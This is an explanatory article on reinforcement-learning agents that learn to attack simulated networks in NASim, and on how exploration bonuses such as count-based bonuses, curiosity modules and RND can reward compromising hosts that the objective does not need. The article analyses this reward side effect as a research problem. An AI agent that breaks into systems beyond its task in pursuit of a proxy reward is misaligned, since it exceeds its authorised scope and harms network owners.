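# Exploration bonuses in reinforcement-learning penetration testing and the compromise of hosts outside the objective

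## How does reinforcement learning train an agent to attack a simulated network?

Penetration testing means attacking a computer network with its owner's permission to find weak points before criminals do. It takes skilled people a lot of time, and since 2018 researchers have tried to automate it with reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. They train these agents mostly on simulated networks, where mistakes do no damage and each attempt takes few resources.

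The designer of the simulation decides what the agent is rewarded for, which is usually gaining control of one of a few valuable machines. An untrained agent can take thousands of steps before it controls one. Some researchers therefore add an exploration bonus (also called intrinsic reward), a second reward that the learning algorithm gives for novelty. But much of what is new to an agent on a network has nothing to do with its objective. Depending on how the training works, the bonus may therefore lead the agent to break into machines it doesn't need.

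### One attack, step by step

Schwartz built the first version of NASim, the Network Attack Simulator, as an honours project at the University of Queensland (*Autonomous Penetration Testing using Reinforcement Learning*, 2018). Simon, Carrasquel and colleagues describe it as the most widely adopted simulator of its kind (*NASimJax*, 2026). In NASim, a host is an entry in a table, with an address, an operating system, some vulnerable software and a value. An exploit is an instruction that changes the entry if certain conditions hold.

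The worked example in NASim's *Understanding Scenarios* has five hosts. One server faces the internet. The hosts behind it are a second server, in a protected subnet (a group of machines that can all exchange traffic), and three user machines, in their own subnet. The objective is to gain root access (full control) on the protected server and on one particular user machine, each worth 1,000. The attack below is a made-up example that uses NASim's action costs.

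| Step | Action | Result | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scan the front server | Reveals vulnerable software | −1 |
| 2 | Exploit on the front server | Gives user access | −3 |
| 3 | Scan the subnets from there | Reveals four more hosts | −1 |
| 4 | Scan the protected server | Reveals vulnerable software | −1 |
| 5 | Exploit on the protected server | Gives root access, worth 1,000 | +999 |
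| 6 | Scan a user machine | Reveals vulnerable software | −1 |
| 7 | Exploit on the user machine | Fails by chance | −2 |
| 8 | Same exploit again | Gives user access | −2 |
| 9 | Privilege escalation on the user machine | Gives root access, worth 1,000 | +999 |

The *state* is the condition of the whole attack at one moment. In Schwartz's first version, it recorded for every machine whether the agent had compromised it, whether the agent could reach it, and whether each kind of vulnerable software was present, absent or still unknown. An *action* is one line of the table. A *policy* is the rule that picks an action for each state, and training changes this rule. An *episode* is one complete attack, from a fresh network until the agent reaches the goal or runs out of steps. The simulator then resets the network and the agent starts again, hundreds or thousands of times.

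What the agent tries to maximise is the *discounted return*, the sum of an episode's rewards with later ones counted for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward of the first step and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. Without discounting, the attack above returns 1,987, which is 2,000 minus 13 in costs. With Schwartz's factor of 0.99, it returns about 1,871. Zhou, Liu, Hou and colleagues (2021) set the factor at 0.9 in *Autonomous Penetration Testing Based on Improved Deep Q-Network*. With that factor, the same attack returns only 1,078, because the second prize comes eight steps after the start and is discounted by more than half.

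Both of these studies train their agents with forms of Q-learning. The agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return it can expect if it takes action a in state s, and after each step it corrects that estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The term in brackets is the prediction error, which equals the reward r just received plus the discounted value of the best action a′ in the new state s′, minus the old estimate. The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves. When the agent first completes step 5 by chance, its estimate for that exploit jumps. The next time it completes step 4, it reaches a state that now has a higher value, so the update raises the estimate for step 4 as well. Over repeated attempts, the estimates for earlier steps also rise, back to the front server. The number of states grows exponentially with the number of machines, so for larger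 computer networks a neural network called a deep Q-network, or DQN, replaces the table of estimates.

This process starts only after the agent has earned a reward at least once, which at first it can do only by luck. Schwartz's deep Q-learning agent began by choosing every action at random, and the share of random choices fell to 5 per cent over training.

The table doesn't show what the agent can see, which depends on NASim's mode. In the fully observable mode, the agent receives the entire state after every step. The partially observable mode is closer to real testing. The agent starts without knowing the location, configuration or value of any host, and each action returns only its own findings. The scan at step 4, for example, returns information about one server's software and nothing about the user machines. Each result also includes a few flags, listed in NASim's *Observation*, that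 mark success, a failed connection, missing privileges, or failure for some other reason such as chance. A single observation is a poor guide to action, so the agent has to draw on earlier ones. Simon and colleagues append the accumulated history to each new observation. However, according to NASim's *Sim-to-Real Gap Considerations*, the agent's list of possible actions contains the address of every host even in this mode, so the agent has the full list of machines from the start.

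### What NASim pays for

NASim's *Actions* lists six types of action: exploits, privilege escalation, and scans of a host's services, its operating system, its running processes and the subnets around it. Each action has a cost and a probability of success. An exploit can succeed only if the agent can reach the victim, either directly from the internet or from a machine it already controls, the firewalls allow the traffic, and the victim runs the software the exploit targets. A successful exploit gives user or root access, depending on its type, and privilege escalation raises user access to root access. Schwartz (2020), in *Network Attack Simulator*, added privilege escalation only in September of that year. The 2018 version had one kind of scan and counted any successful exploit as a full compromise.

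The *task reward* (also extrinsic reward) is what the environment itself pays. Zhou and colleagues write its total over an attack as

R = Σ value(h) − Σ cost(a)

where the first sum runs over the hosts the agent has compromised and the second over all the actions it has taken. In their 17-host test network two hosts are worth 100 each and nearly all the rest are worth 0, while actions cost between 1 and 3. One machine is a honeypot, a decoy that defenders set out for intruders. It carries a value of −100, and attacking it ends the episode.

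Apart from the honeypot, this formula has no penalty for breaking into a machine that does not matter. A host of value 0 adds nothing to the first sum. Compromising one lowers the agent's total reward only slightly, because the actions spent there subtract a few points, compared with a reward of 100, and the delay means any later reward is discounted a little more.

### Why the reward becomes sparse

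A reward is *sparse* when almost every step brings zero or a small cost. Even in the efficient attack above, seven of the nine steps brought only costs. This proportion rises sharply as a network grows, because the total number of machines increases much faster than the number of valuable ones. In the standard illustration, Zhou and colleagues kept the number of valuable hosts at two while the network grew. An agent must pick both a host and an operation to carry out on it, so the number of possible actions is the number of hosts multiplied by the number of operations.

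| Hosts | Valuable hosts | Operations per host | Possible actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 2 | 12 | 204 |
| 80 | 2 | 18 | 1,440 |
| 120 | 2 | 18 | 2,160 |
| 150 | 2 | 18 | 2,700 |

The third network has 100 hosts in one of the paper's tables but 120 in the text and plots. The authors added a curiosity bonus and made several other changes to the agents they trained on these networks.

NASim's *Benchmark Scenarios* reports that an agent choosing actions uniformly at random needs an average of 108 steps over 100 runs to reach the goal on a network of 3 hosts, 502 on one of 8, 1,371 on one of 16 and 17,211 on one of 95. Size doesn't explain all of the increase, since the 95-host network also has many more exploits to choose from. Layout matters too. A 16-host network with two subnets takes 655 steps, less than half the 1,371 needed on the one with six. On the 8-host network, the random agent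 reaches the goal but still finishes with an average total score of −470, because it loses more points on wasted actions than it gains in rewards.

Zhou and colleagues ended every episode after 2,000 steps, but a random agent needs about 6,300 to reach the goal in a 38-host NASim benchmark with 684 possible actions. Their 80-host network has about twice as many hosts and actions, so most early episodes presumably ended well short of the goal. A low discount factor makes the problem worse. At 0.9, a reward of 100 that is fifty steps away is discounted to about 0.5, which is less than the smallest penalty for taking an action.

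### Which hosts does the agent need?

A *target host* (a "sensitive host" in NASim) is a machine whose compromise is the objective. A *stepping stone* has no value of its own, but the agent must compromise it to reach a target host, as with the front server in the attack above. Any other machine is an *unneeded host*. To *touch* a host is to scan or attack it, and to *compromise* it is to gain user or root access. In the nine-step attack, the agent left two unneeded hosts alone, both of them user machines.

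Whether a compromised machine counts as a stepping stone or an unneeded compromise depends on the agent's route. If either of two machines in a subnet would provide a way through, the one the agent uses is a stepping stone, and the other is an unneeded compromise if the agent takes it as well. If the agent goes through subnets it could have avoided, every machine on its path still counts as a stepping stone, so this definition tends to undercount unneeded compromises. NASim's *Environment* uses a stricter measure, defining the best possible score by assuming that the agent exploits only the target hosts and, on the shortest path to them, one host in each subnet it has to cross. By that measure, most machines in a typical test network don't need to be compromised. Schwartz's three 16-machine scenarios each had two target hosts and required at least three compromises, so an ideal attack would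 leave thirteen machines untouched.

An ideal attack, however, assumes that the attacker knows where the targets are. Since a December 2021 release, Schwartz's simulator has shown the agent a host's value once the agent gains any level of access to that host. Before that, the agent saw the value only on the step when it received it as reward. Either way, the agent has to break in to find out. Suppose ten machines look alike from outside and one of them is the target. An agent that opens them in random order will compromise four or five others first, on average. Those compromises are unnecessary in hindsight, but they don't indicate a fault in the reward, because the agent had no other way to find the target.

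Whether an agent needs to break into other machines to find its targets depends on how it is trained. *NASimEmu* (Janisch, Pevný and Lisý, 2023) observes that researchers commonly train and test an agent on the same fixed network. The trained agent has then in effect memorised where the targets are and how to reach them, even though its observations at the start of each episode may hide their location. If it still breaks into other machines, it is not searching for the targets. *NASimEmu* can vary the network between episodes and shuffles the addresses, so even a well-trained agent has to do some searching. It also lets the agent decide when to stop, because a real attacker would not know how many sensitive machines there are. Under that rule, compromising another machine after the last target may be a reasonable precaution.

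The December 2021 change also makes it possible to judge individual steps in the compromise of a single host. User access is enough to reveal that a machine is worthless, so escalating to root access after that is unneeded even by the lenient standard.

### The example network

Later calculations use a network of eight hosts, small enough to work through by hand. At the start, the agent can reach only host A, a stepping stone worth 0. From A it can reach the other seven: the target host, worth 100, and six hosts worth 0. Every action succeeds and reduces the reward by 1, the discount factor is 0.99, and the episode ends when the agent compromises the target host. The layout is the same in every episode, so a fully trained agent no longer needs to search, and any of the six hosts it still compromises is unneeded in the strict sense.

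## How do exploration bonuses turn novelty into reward?

After each training step, the learning algorithm computes an exploration bonus from its record of past steps and adds it to the task reward. The simulator does not change. In the Q-learning update, r is now the sum of the two rewards, so bonuses carry back to the estimates for earlier steps, just as the 1,000 points for a target host do. The agent can therefore learn whole routes to novel states. The methods below differ mainly in how they measure novelty, which determines what earns a bonus and when the bonuses should stop.

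### Counting visits

The simplest measure of novelty is a count. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) traces exploration bonuses back to Dyna-Q+, an algorithm that Sutton published in 1990. Its bonus depended on how recently the agent had visited a state. Strehl and Littman (2008), in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*, used the number of visits instead. Their algorithm, MBIE-EB (model-based interval estimation with exploration bonus), keeps a table n(s, a) of how often the agent has taken each action in each state. The bonus is

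β / √n(s, a)

The square root comes from statistics. If the agent tries an action n times and averages the rewards, the likely error of that average shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so it takes four times as many tries to halve the error. MBIE-EB also records which states followed each action, and from this record and the average rewards it calculates a value for every action in every state:

Q(s, a) = R̂(s, a) + γ Σ T̂(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′) + β / √n(s, a)

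Here R̂ is the average reward so far, T̂ is the observed frequency of each next state s′, and the sum runs over all next states. The agent always takes the action with the highest value. With a large enough β, these values are almost never lower than the true ones, so the agent doesn't dismiss a good action after a few unlucky tries. If an action looks better than it is, the agent tries it, the count rises and the value falls.

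Strehl and Littman proved that an agent of this kind learns efficiently in any environment with finitely many states and actions. For a chosen tolerance ε and failure probability δ, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of steps on which the agent's policy is more than ε worse than the best possible policy is at most about

|S|²|A| / (ε³(1 − γ)⁶)

where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions, and the formula leaves out constants and logarithms. An algorithm with a polynomial limit like this one is "PAC-MDP", short for "probably approximately correct in Markov decision processes".

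In the proof, a state-action pair counts as "known" once the agent has tried it m times, for some large m. While the agent stays among known pairs, its model is accurate and its policy is close to the best. If it has a fair chance of leaving them, it will soon try an unknown pair, which can happen only a limited number of times. The theorem puts no limit on when the poor steps occur, because an agent may first reach some part of its environment very late.

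The guarantee is very weak in practice. Before the agent takes the target host, the example network has 65 states, which are the starting state and the 64 combinations of the six unneeded hosts after the agent has taken A. With eight actions, one per host, a discount factor of 0.99, rewards rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 3 × 10¹⁹ steps. The best lower limit Strehl and Littman knew of gives about 520,000 steps for the hardest environment of that size. Later algorithms have better guarantees, according to *Approximate Exploration through State Abstraction* (2018).

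The proof also requires a very large bonus weight:

β = (1 / (1 − γ)) √(ln(2|S||A|m/δ) / 2)

At a discount factor of 0.99, this weight is more than 100 times the largest possible reward for a single step. An agent trained with a much smaller weight uses the same formula but doesn't have the same guarantee.

How quickly the bonus shrinks also affects how much the agent explores. After 100 visits, a bonus of β/√n is a tenth of its first value, and a bonus of β/n is a hundredth. Kolter and Ng proved in 2009 that any algorithm whose bonus shrinks as fast as 1/n explores too little to be PAC-MDP.

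However, a count measures visits, not how much the agent has left to learn. In the example network every action succeeds, so the agent learns everything about an action from one attempt. The second attempt in the same state still earns 71 per cent of the first bonus, and the hundredth earns 10 per cent.

### Counting when states rarely recur

A table of counts is useful only if the agent returns to the same states. On a network of 100 hosts, a state that recorded only whether the agent had compromised each host would have 2¹⁰⁰ possible values, or about 10³⁰. Far into an attack, the agent would rarely meet the same state twice. Strehl and Littman's limit is then of no practical use, as *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* points out, and every unvisited state has a count of zero, however much it resembles a familiar one.

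Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, derive a substitute for the count from a density model. This is a model that learns from the states so far how probable each state is. It gives the current state a probability ρ, then trains on that state once more and gives it a new probability ρ′. The less familiar the state was, the larger the rise relative to ρ. The *pseudo-count* is

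N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

If the model only records frequencies, this formula returns the true count. A state that made up 2 of the first 100 steps has ρ = 2/100 and, after one more visit, ρ′ = 3/101, which gives N̂ = 2. A model that generalises can also give a positive count to a state the agent has never visited. If the state resembles familiar ones, ρ might rise only from 0.010 to 0.012 after the first visit, which gives a pseudo-count of about 5.

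Bellemare and colleagues set the bonus at β/√(N̂ + 0.01), so the bonus for a completely new state is ten times β. They chose β = 0.05 after a coarse search. In a test on the Atari game *Freeway*, their pseudo-counts (N̂) rose roughly in line with the true counts but were only a fraction of their size, so a bonus based on them fades more slowly than one based on true counts. They also proved that, for a certain class of models, 1/√N̂ is at least as large as the information gain, which measures how much an observation changes a model.

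Their best-known result was on *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which rewards are rare and the first level has 24 rooms full of traps. Most earlier agents scored close to zero. Within 50 million frames, an agent with the bonus learned to move consistently through 15 rooms. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) later used a neural network, PixelCNN, as the density model.

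Tang, Houthooft and colleagues (2017), in *#Exploration*, found a simpler way to group similar states. They convert each state s into a short code φ(s) with a hash function and count how often each code has occurred:

bonus = β / √n(φ(s))

One of their hash functions, SimHash, multiplies the state by a fixed random matrix and keeps only the sign of each result. A matrix with k rows gives a k-bit code, and similar states tend to share a code. If k is small, many different states share one count and their bonuses fade together, whereas a large k separates them so that each can earn its own bonus. For images, they also trained a network to produce the codes. In tests on four simulated control tasks with sparse rewards, the agent using the basic method earned some reward on all four, while the same algorithm with only random noise for exploration failed on every one.

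Tang and colleagues count states instead of the state-action pairs that Strehl and Littman count. They also tried counting pairs and found no significant gain. A more important difference is how the bonus affects the agent's decisions. Strehl and Littman's algorithm, MBIE-EB, recalculates its values before each action, so a change in one bonus can immediately affect decisions many steps away. With the learning algorithms that researchers use with large networks, the agent has to reach a new state before that state can be assigned a bonus, and the algorithm then needs many updates to pass the bonus back to earlier decisions. At the start of training, the agent therefore still depends on random actions to find anything new.

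### Predicting the result of an action

A second family of bonuses measures surprise instead of rarity. The algorithm predicts what an action will lead to and pays the agent in proportion to the error. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, use the example of an agent watching leaves move in the wind. It can't predict where each leaf will be, so an error measured on the raw image stays high, although the leaves have no effect on the agent. Their *curiosity module*, or ICM (Intrinsic Curiosity Module), tries to leave out such details. It consists of three neural networks:

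- The encoder φ turns the state s into a list of numbers φ(s), called features.
- The inverse model receives the features of two successive states, φ(s) and φ(s′), and predicts which action a the agent took between them. Its errors also train the encoder, which learns to keep the information that helps to identify the action.
- The forward model receives φ(s) and a, and predicts the features of the next state, φ̂(s′).

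The bonus is the error of the forward model:

bonus = (η/2) ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

The double bars stand for the distance between the two lists, and η is a scaling factor. Suppose the forward model predicts (0.2, 0.9) for two features, and their values in the next state are (1.0, 0.9). With η = 1, the bonus is 0.32. If the model later predicts (0.9, 0.9) for the same step, the bonus falls to 0.005.

The bonus should fade as the forward model improves, not necessarily with each visit. A state the agent has never reached earns little bonus if the model can predict it from similar cases. An action with a random result can keep producing prediction errors, and therefore a bonus, however often the agent repeats it.

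Pathak and colleagues tested the module in a 3D maze of nine rooms. The only reward was +1 for finding a vest, which could be about 350 steps away even by the best route. They describe curiosity as crucial to solving the tasks with the sparsest rewards.

The features that the forward model has to predict keep changing because the encoder learns throughout training. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, tested whether the encoder needs to learn. They trained agents on curiosity reward alone, using either an encoder that learned from an inverse model or one that kept its initial random weights. Agents with the learned encoder scored higher than random play in 75 per cent of the Atari games, and agents with the fixed encoder did so in 70 per cent. Random features were nearly as good for exploration within one environment, but learned features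 carried over better to new levels of *Super Mario Bros*.

### Predicting a random network

*Random network distillation*, or RND, also relies on a network with random weights but doesn't predict the result of an action at all. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, feed each new state s′ to two networks. The target network f starts with random weights and never changes. The predictor f̂ trains on the states the agent visits, and its task is to reproduce the target network's output. The bonus is its error:

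bonus = ‖f̂(s′) − f(s′)‖²

Although the output of f has no meaning of its own, the method works because a neural network usually makes smaller errors on inputs that resemble its training data, so a large error indicates an unfamiliar state. The paper tested this on images of handwritten digits. The predictor was trained mostly on zeros, which stood for familiar states, and on varying numbers of images of a second digit. Its error on new images of the second digit fell as the number of training examples of that digit increased.

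A predictor that learned to copy the target network perfectly would give a bonus of zero everywhere, even in states the agent had never visited. The paper acknowledges this possibility, but the digit experiment suggests that ordinary training doesn't produce such a predictor.

RND also avoids one weakness of the curiosity module. An action may lead to different states by chance, but f always gives the same output for the same state. The predictor can therefore learn the output for each possible next state, and the bonus for those states should fade as they recur. However, if the states contain endless random detail, new ones can keep appearing.

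Without any task reward, an RND agent consistently found more than half of the 24 rooms in *Montezuma's Revenge*. With both the task reward and the RND bonus, the best agent often found 22. Most of these experiments used about 2 billion frames, while Bellemare and colleagues counted 15 rooms after 50 million, so the difference in rooms found doesn't show how much better RND is as a bonus.

### Adding the bonus to the task reward

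The simplest way to use a bonus is to add it directly to the task reward, as Pathak and colleagues do. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) gives a more general form, the weighted sum:

r = task reward + β × bonus

The plain sum also weights the bonus, through the factor η in the curiosity module. Researchers usually train the agent on the combined reward but measure its performance on the task reward alone, so an agent that collects a large bonus but never reaches its target still scores poorly. However, unneeded compromises reduce the task reward so little that this score may hardly reveal them.

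The right weight is hard to choose because prediction errors vary greatly in size between environments and over the course of training. Burda and colleagues therefore divide the RND bonus by a running estimate of the standard deviation of the bonus returns (the discounted sums of bonuses). This normalisation keeps the bonus's scale more consistent, but it can also slow the bonus's decline. If all the errors shrink during training, the divisor shrinks too, and the bonus falls less than the raw error. If the divisor reflected only recent returns, the average bonus might hardly fall at all, though familiar states would still earn less than new ones.

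RND also needs normalised inputs. The target network can't adjust to data on an unusual scale, and its outputs may then hardly differ between states. Burda and colleagues subtract each input's running mean, divide by its running standard deviation, and clip the result to between −5 and 5.

A third way to combine the rewards is to learn a separate value for each. The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from there, and a return is a sum, so the two parts can simply be added at the end:

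V(s) = V_task(s) + V_bonus(s)

Estimating the values of the task reward and the bonus separately allows each to have its own discount factor. When Burda and colleagues trained agents on both rewards, a higher discount factor for the task reward improved performance, while a higher one for the bonus reduced exploration. But when the agent trained on the bonus alone, it found more rooms with a discount factor of 0.999 than with 0.99. Separating the values brought no benefit by itself, since a single combined estimate did slightly better when both returns stopped at the end of the episode.

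### What happens at the end of an episode

Separate values also make it possible to treat the end of an episode differently for each reward. The return from the task reward normally stops there. The return from the bonus can carry on into the next episode. In that case, the estimate for the last step includes the discounted bonus value of the next episode's first state:

last step, task: r_task

last step, bonus: r_bonus + γ V_bonus(first state of the next episode)

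Burda and colleagues argue for carrying the bonus over from one episode to the next, because a new state is worth finding in either. They give the example of a player who attempts a difficult jump towards what may be a secret room. The player would be too cautious if a failed jump ended all future reward, but a player who fails loses only the time it takes to play back to the same place. In their experiments, agents trained on the bonus alone found more rooms when it carried over. When agents also received the task reward, their average score was about the same either way.

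The task return is counted only within each episode. If it carried over into the next one, an agent could collect an easy reward near the start, end the game on purpose and repeat this forever.

In the example network, the episode ends when the agent takes the target host. If the bonus return ends there too, the agent gives up any bonuses it could still have earned in that episode. If the return carries over into the next episode, the agent can collect them after the reset, so it loses less by finishing.

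### Lifelong and per-episode bonuses

All the bonuses so far are *lifelong*, meaning they measure novelty over all of training, and resetting the simulator doesn't reset the counts or the predictor. A *per-episode* bonus starts each episode with an empty record. Suppose an agent reaches a certain state once per episode. A lifelong count bonus is β the first time, β/10 in the 100th episode and β/100 in the 10,000th. A per-episode count bonus is β every time, and falls only if the agent returns to the state within the same episode.

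Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020), in *Never Give Up*, explain why a designer might want a bonus that doesn't fade. Once a lifelong bonus has faded, the agent has no reason to return to a state, even if unexplored territory lies beyond it. The bonus may also run out before the agent has learned to find the task reward, and exploration then becomes undirected again. Their method, which shares its name with the paper, multiplies a per-episode bonus by a lifelong factor:

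bonus = (1 / √n_ep(s)) × min{max{α, 1}, 5}

The first part is a count bonus. The algorithm stores the states from the current episode and compares the new state with the most similar ones. It uses the sum of their similarities as the count n_ep, so a state unlike all the others earns a large bonus. The comparison uses features from an inverse model, as in the curiosity module, so that differences the agent can't influence have little effect.

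The factor α comes from RND. It equals 1 when the predictor's error is average and rises when the error is above average. The formula keeps α between 1 and 5, so the agent can receive up to five times the per-episode bonus for a state that is new to the whole of training. Because α never falls below 1, the lifelong part can increase the bonus but not reduce it, and the agent still receives the full per-episode bonus for a state it has visited thousands of times.

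Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues point out that the bonus will always partly drive any policy trained on it, so their agent also learns a policy with a bonus weight of zero. In *Pitfall!*, another Atari game with very sparse rewards, the method reached an average score of 8,400. According to the paper, no earlier algorithm had scored above zero without human demonstrations or hand-made features. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Versus Evolution Strategies* (2021) describes a later agent, Agent57, which chooses during training among policies that range from very exploratory to purely task-driven.

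With a per-episode bonus, however, each reset makes every state novel again. If bonus returns carry over the end of an episode, the agent could gain by ending it early and collecting the same bonuses again. Burda and colleagues kept the task return within the episode to prevent the same kind of loop.

### The methods compared

| Method | What it counts or predicts | Does the bonus fade? | Computation |
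|---|---|---|---|
| MBIE-EB | Counts each action in each state | Yes, as 1/√n | A table of counts, and new values for all states after each change to the model |
| Pseudo-counts | Estimates a count from a density model | Yes, as the estimated count rises | One update of the density model per state |
| Hashing | Counts codes shared by similar states | Yes, as 1/√n for each code | One matrix multiplication and one table entry with SimHash |
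| Curiosity module (ICM) | Predicts the features of the next state | Yes, if the result is predictable | Training of an encoder and two models |
| RND | Predicts the output of a fixed random network | Yes, as similar states recur | One pass through each of two networks, and training of one |
| Never Give Up | Estimates a count within the episode, multiplied by an RND factor | Only down to the per-episode bonus | A search of the episode's memory, plus RND and training of the features |

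All of these methods date from 2020 or earlier, but researchers still used two of them in 2025, the curiosity module as a point of comparison and RND as the starting point for a new method. *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (2025), a study of exploration in simulated zebrafish, implements the curiosity module alongside two other prediction-based bonuses. One of these two, called disagreement, trains three forward models and rewards the agent according to how much their predictions differ. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) modifies RND to make its bonus more consistent. It replaces the target network's fixed output with samples from a normal distribution, which also makes it possible to analyse how the bonus shrinks. Two papers are too few to establish either method as the standard choice.

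## Which events on a network earn a bonus?

An exploration bonus depends on the numbers that the learning algorithm receives as the state. In a video game these are usually the screen's pixels, most of which change when the player enters a new room. On a simulated network they are entries in a table of hosts. An action earns a bonus if it produces entries that the algorithm has rarely received or can't yet predict, so the table's contents determine which events are rewarded.

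### What NASim records about each host

NASim stores the condition of the network as a table with one row per host, as NASim's *State* explains. Each row has the eleven fields listed in NASim's *HostVector*:

| Field | Content | Can an attack change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Subnet address | The subnet the host belongs to | No |
| Host address | The host's number within the subnet | No |
| Compromised | Whether the agent has broken in | Yes |
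| Reachable | Whether the agent can get to the host from its present position | Yes |
| Discovered | Whether the agent has found the host | Yes |
| Value | The reward for compromising the host | No |
| Discovery value | The reward, if any, for finding the host | No |
| Access | None, user or root | Yes |
| Operating system | One yes-or-no entry per system | No |
| Services | One yes-or-no entry per service that an exploit could target | No |
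| Processes | One yes-or-no entry per process that could allow privilege escalation | No |

The last column follows Simon and colleagues' redesign of NASim, which has no separate "compromised" field. In their version, only reachability, discovery and access change during an episode.

The subnet address takes one entry per possible subnet, and the host address takes one per possible host number. A row's length is therefore the number of subnets, plus the size of the largest subnet, plus six single entries, plus the numbers of operating systems, services and processes. The 17-host network in *Autonomous Penetration Testing Based on Improved Deep Q-Network* has seven subnets of up to five hosts, two operating systems, five services and three processes, so each host's row has 28 entries.

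In fully observable mode, the agent receives this whole table. In partially observable mode, NASim's default, it receives a table of the same shape with only the latest findings filled in.

### What each action changes

The next table combines NASim's list of possible results with the accounts that Schwartz and Simon and colleagues give of the network's state.

| Action | Change in the network's state | Finding in the partially observable mode |
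|---|---|---|
| Scan of services, operating system or processes | None | The software on that host |
| Scan of the surrounding subnets | "Discovered" for each new host | The addresses of those hosts |
| Successful exploit | "Compromised" and "access" for the victim, and "reachable" for any hosts it opens up | The access gained and the host's value |
| Successful privilege escalation | "Access" for the victim | The new level of access |
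| Failed action | None | Only a flag |

The two modes therefore reward different behaviour. If the algorithm computes its bonus from the full table, scanning a host's software produces no new state, because the table already contains the result. Only discoveries, compromises and escalations can produce one. In the partially observable mode, a scan's result is a new observation and can also earn a bonus.

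In both modes, a compromise changes the victim's "compromised" and "access" fields in the same way whether the host is worth 0 or 100, so a count-based bonus is the same for both. A bonus based on prediction error may differ somewhat, because in the partially observable mode the number 100 appears in the target host's row when the agent gains access. But the agent still earns a bonus for the other changes when it compromises a host worth 0.

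Compromising a host also gives the agent more chances to find something new. In NASim, the agent can scan a host's services and operating system from outside, but it needs access to the host to scan its processes, scan the subnets around it or escalate privileges. Breaking into a host that the objective doesn't require therefore lets the agent try three more types of action, each of which may have a result it hasn't seen before.

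Some of this novelty leads towards the objective. In the example network, compromising the stepping stone A changes nine entries: two in A's own row and the "reachable" field of each of the seven hosts behind it, while compromising an unneeded host changes only two. A curiosity module that used the raw table as its features and initially predicted no change would therefore make its largest error on A.

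In their large-scale study of curiosity, Burda and colleagues suggest a similar reason for its success in video games. Designers guide players through a game with a sequence of new challenges, so seeking novelty often raises the score too. In a few games, though, a curious agent did worse than one that acted at random. On a network, a stepping stone gives the agent access to new hosts, much as finishing a level in a game gives access to the next, but most unneeded hosts provide no further access.

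Simulator designers can also create novelty by adding a field to the observation. Version 0.7.5 of NASim added the flag for chance failures because some later observations had been indistinguishable from the initial one, according to *Welcome to Network Attack Simulator's documentation!*. With the flag, a chance failure produces a distinct observation, which a bonus can count separately.

### Six novelties or 64

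The novelty of the unneeded hosts depends on what the algorithm counts. Suppose an agent in the example network has taken A but not the target host. The figures below are an original calculation, not a published result.

| What the bonus counts | Possible cases among the six unneeded hosts | Fewest episodes needed to see every case |
|---|---|---|
| Each compromised host separately | 6 | 1 |
| The state of the whole network | 64 | 20 |
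| The order in which the agent took the hosts | 1,957 | 720 |

If the algorithm keeps one count per host, there are only six novelties, and the agent can collect them all in a single episode. If it keeps one count per state of the whole network, there are 2⁶ = 64, because each of the six hosts is either compromised or not. All but one of these states include at least one unneeded compromise. The agent needs at least 20 episodes to see them all, because 20 of them have exactly three hosts compromised and an episode can pass through only one of those.

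Counting whole states also makes the bonus fade more slowly. Suppose the agent compromises all six hosts in a random order in each of 100 episodes, and the bonus is β/√n. With one count per host, each count reaches 100, and the six compromises together earn 0.6β in the last episode. With whole states, the same visits are spread over many more counts. The agent has seen most combinations of three compromised hosts only about five times, for example, so the six compromises still earn about 1.8β.

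NASim's observation mode can determine which of these cases applies, even if the designer didn't intend it. In the partially observable mode, a successful exploit on one host gives the same observation whatever else the agent has compromised, so counting single observations amounts to counting per host. The full table distinguishes all 64 configurations. If the agent also receives a history of its observations, as in Simon and colleagues' experiments, the number of cases depends on the form of that history. A history that only accumulates facts about each host gives 64 cases, and one that preserves the order of events gives 1,957.

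Realistic scenarios have far more configurations. NASim distinguishes three levels of access, so six hosts have 3⁶ = 729 configurations instead of 64. In Schwartz's 16-machine scenarios, an ideal attack leaves thirteen machines untouched. Together, those thirteen have 8,192 configurations with two levels of access and about 1.6 million with three.

Most practical bonuses probably fall between a count per host and a count per state. Hashing, pseudo-counts and random network distillation (RND) let familiar states reduce the bonus for similar ones, so the 64th configuration would rarely count as completely new. The curiosity module may come closer to six, the per-host figure. Its forward model, which predicts the next state's features, could learn that an exploit on a certain host changes that host's row in the same way whatever the state of the other hosts. But it would have to learn this from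 data, and what it learns about one host may not carry over to the next, because by default NASim joins the rows into one long list in which each host has its own positions.

### Does the curiosity module ignore unneeded hosts?

The curiosity module is meant to filter out only what the agent doesn't affect. Burda and colleagues explain that features learned from an inverse model should represent the things under the agent's immediate control. The filter is therefore not designed to exclude a host that the agent can affect, even if that host is irrelevant to the objective.

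Compromising an unneeded host is entirely under the agent's control. To infer from two successive states that the agent exploited the fifth host rather than the sixth, the inverse model needs features that show which host's "compromised" and "access" fields changed. Its training therefore favours the features that record unneeded compromises.

The same training does little to make the encoder keep the host's value, because the inverse model can identify an exploit from the change in access whether the host was worth 0 or 100. The value may remain in the features, but the encoder could discard the one field that separates a target host from a worthless one. Burda and colleagues note more generally that features learned this way may omit important parts of the environment that the agent can't immediately affect.

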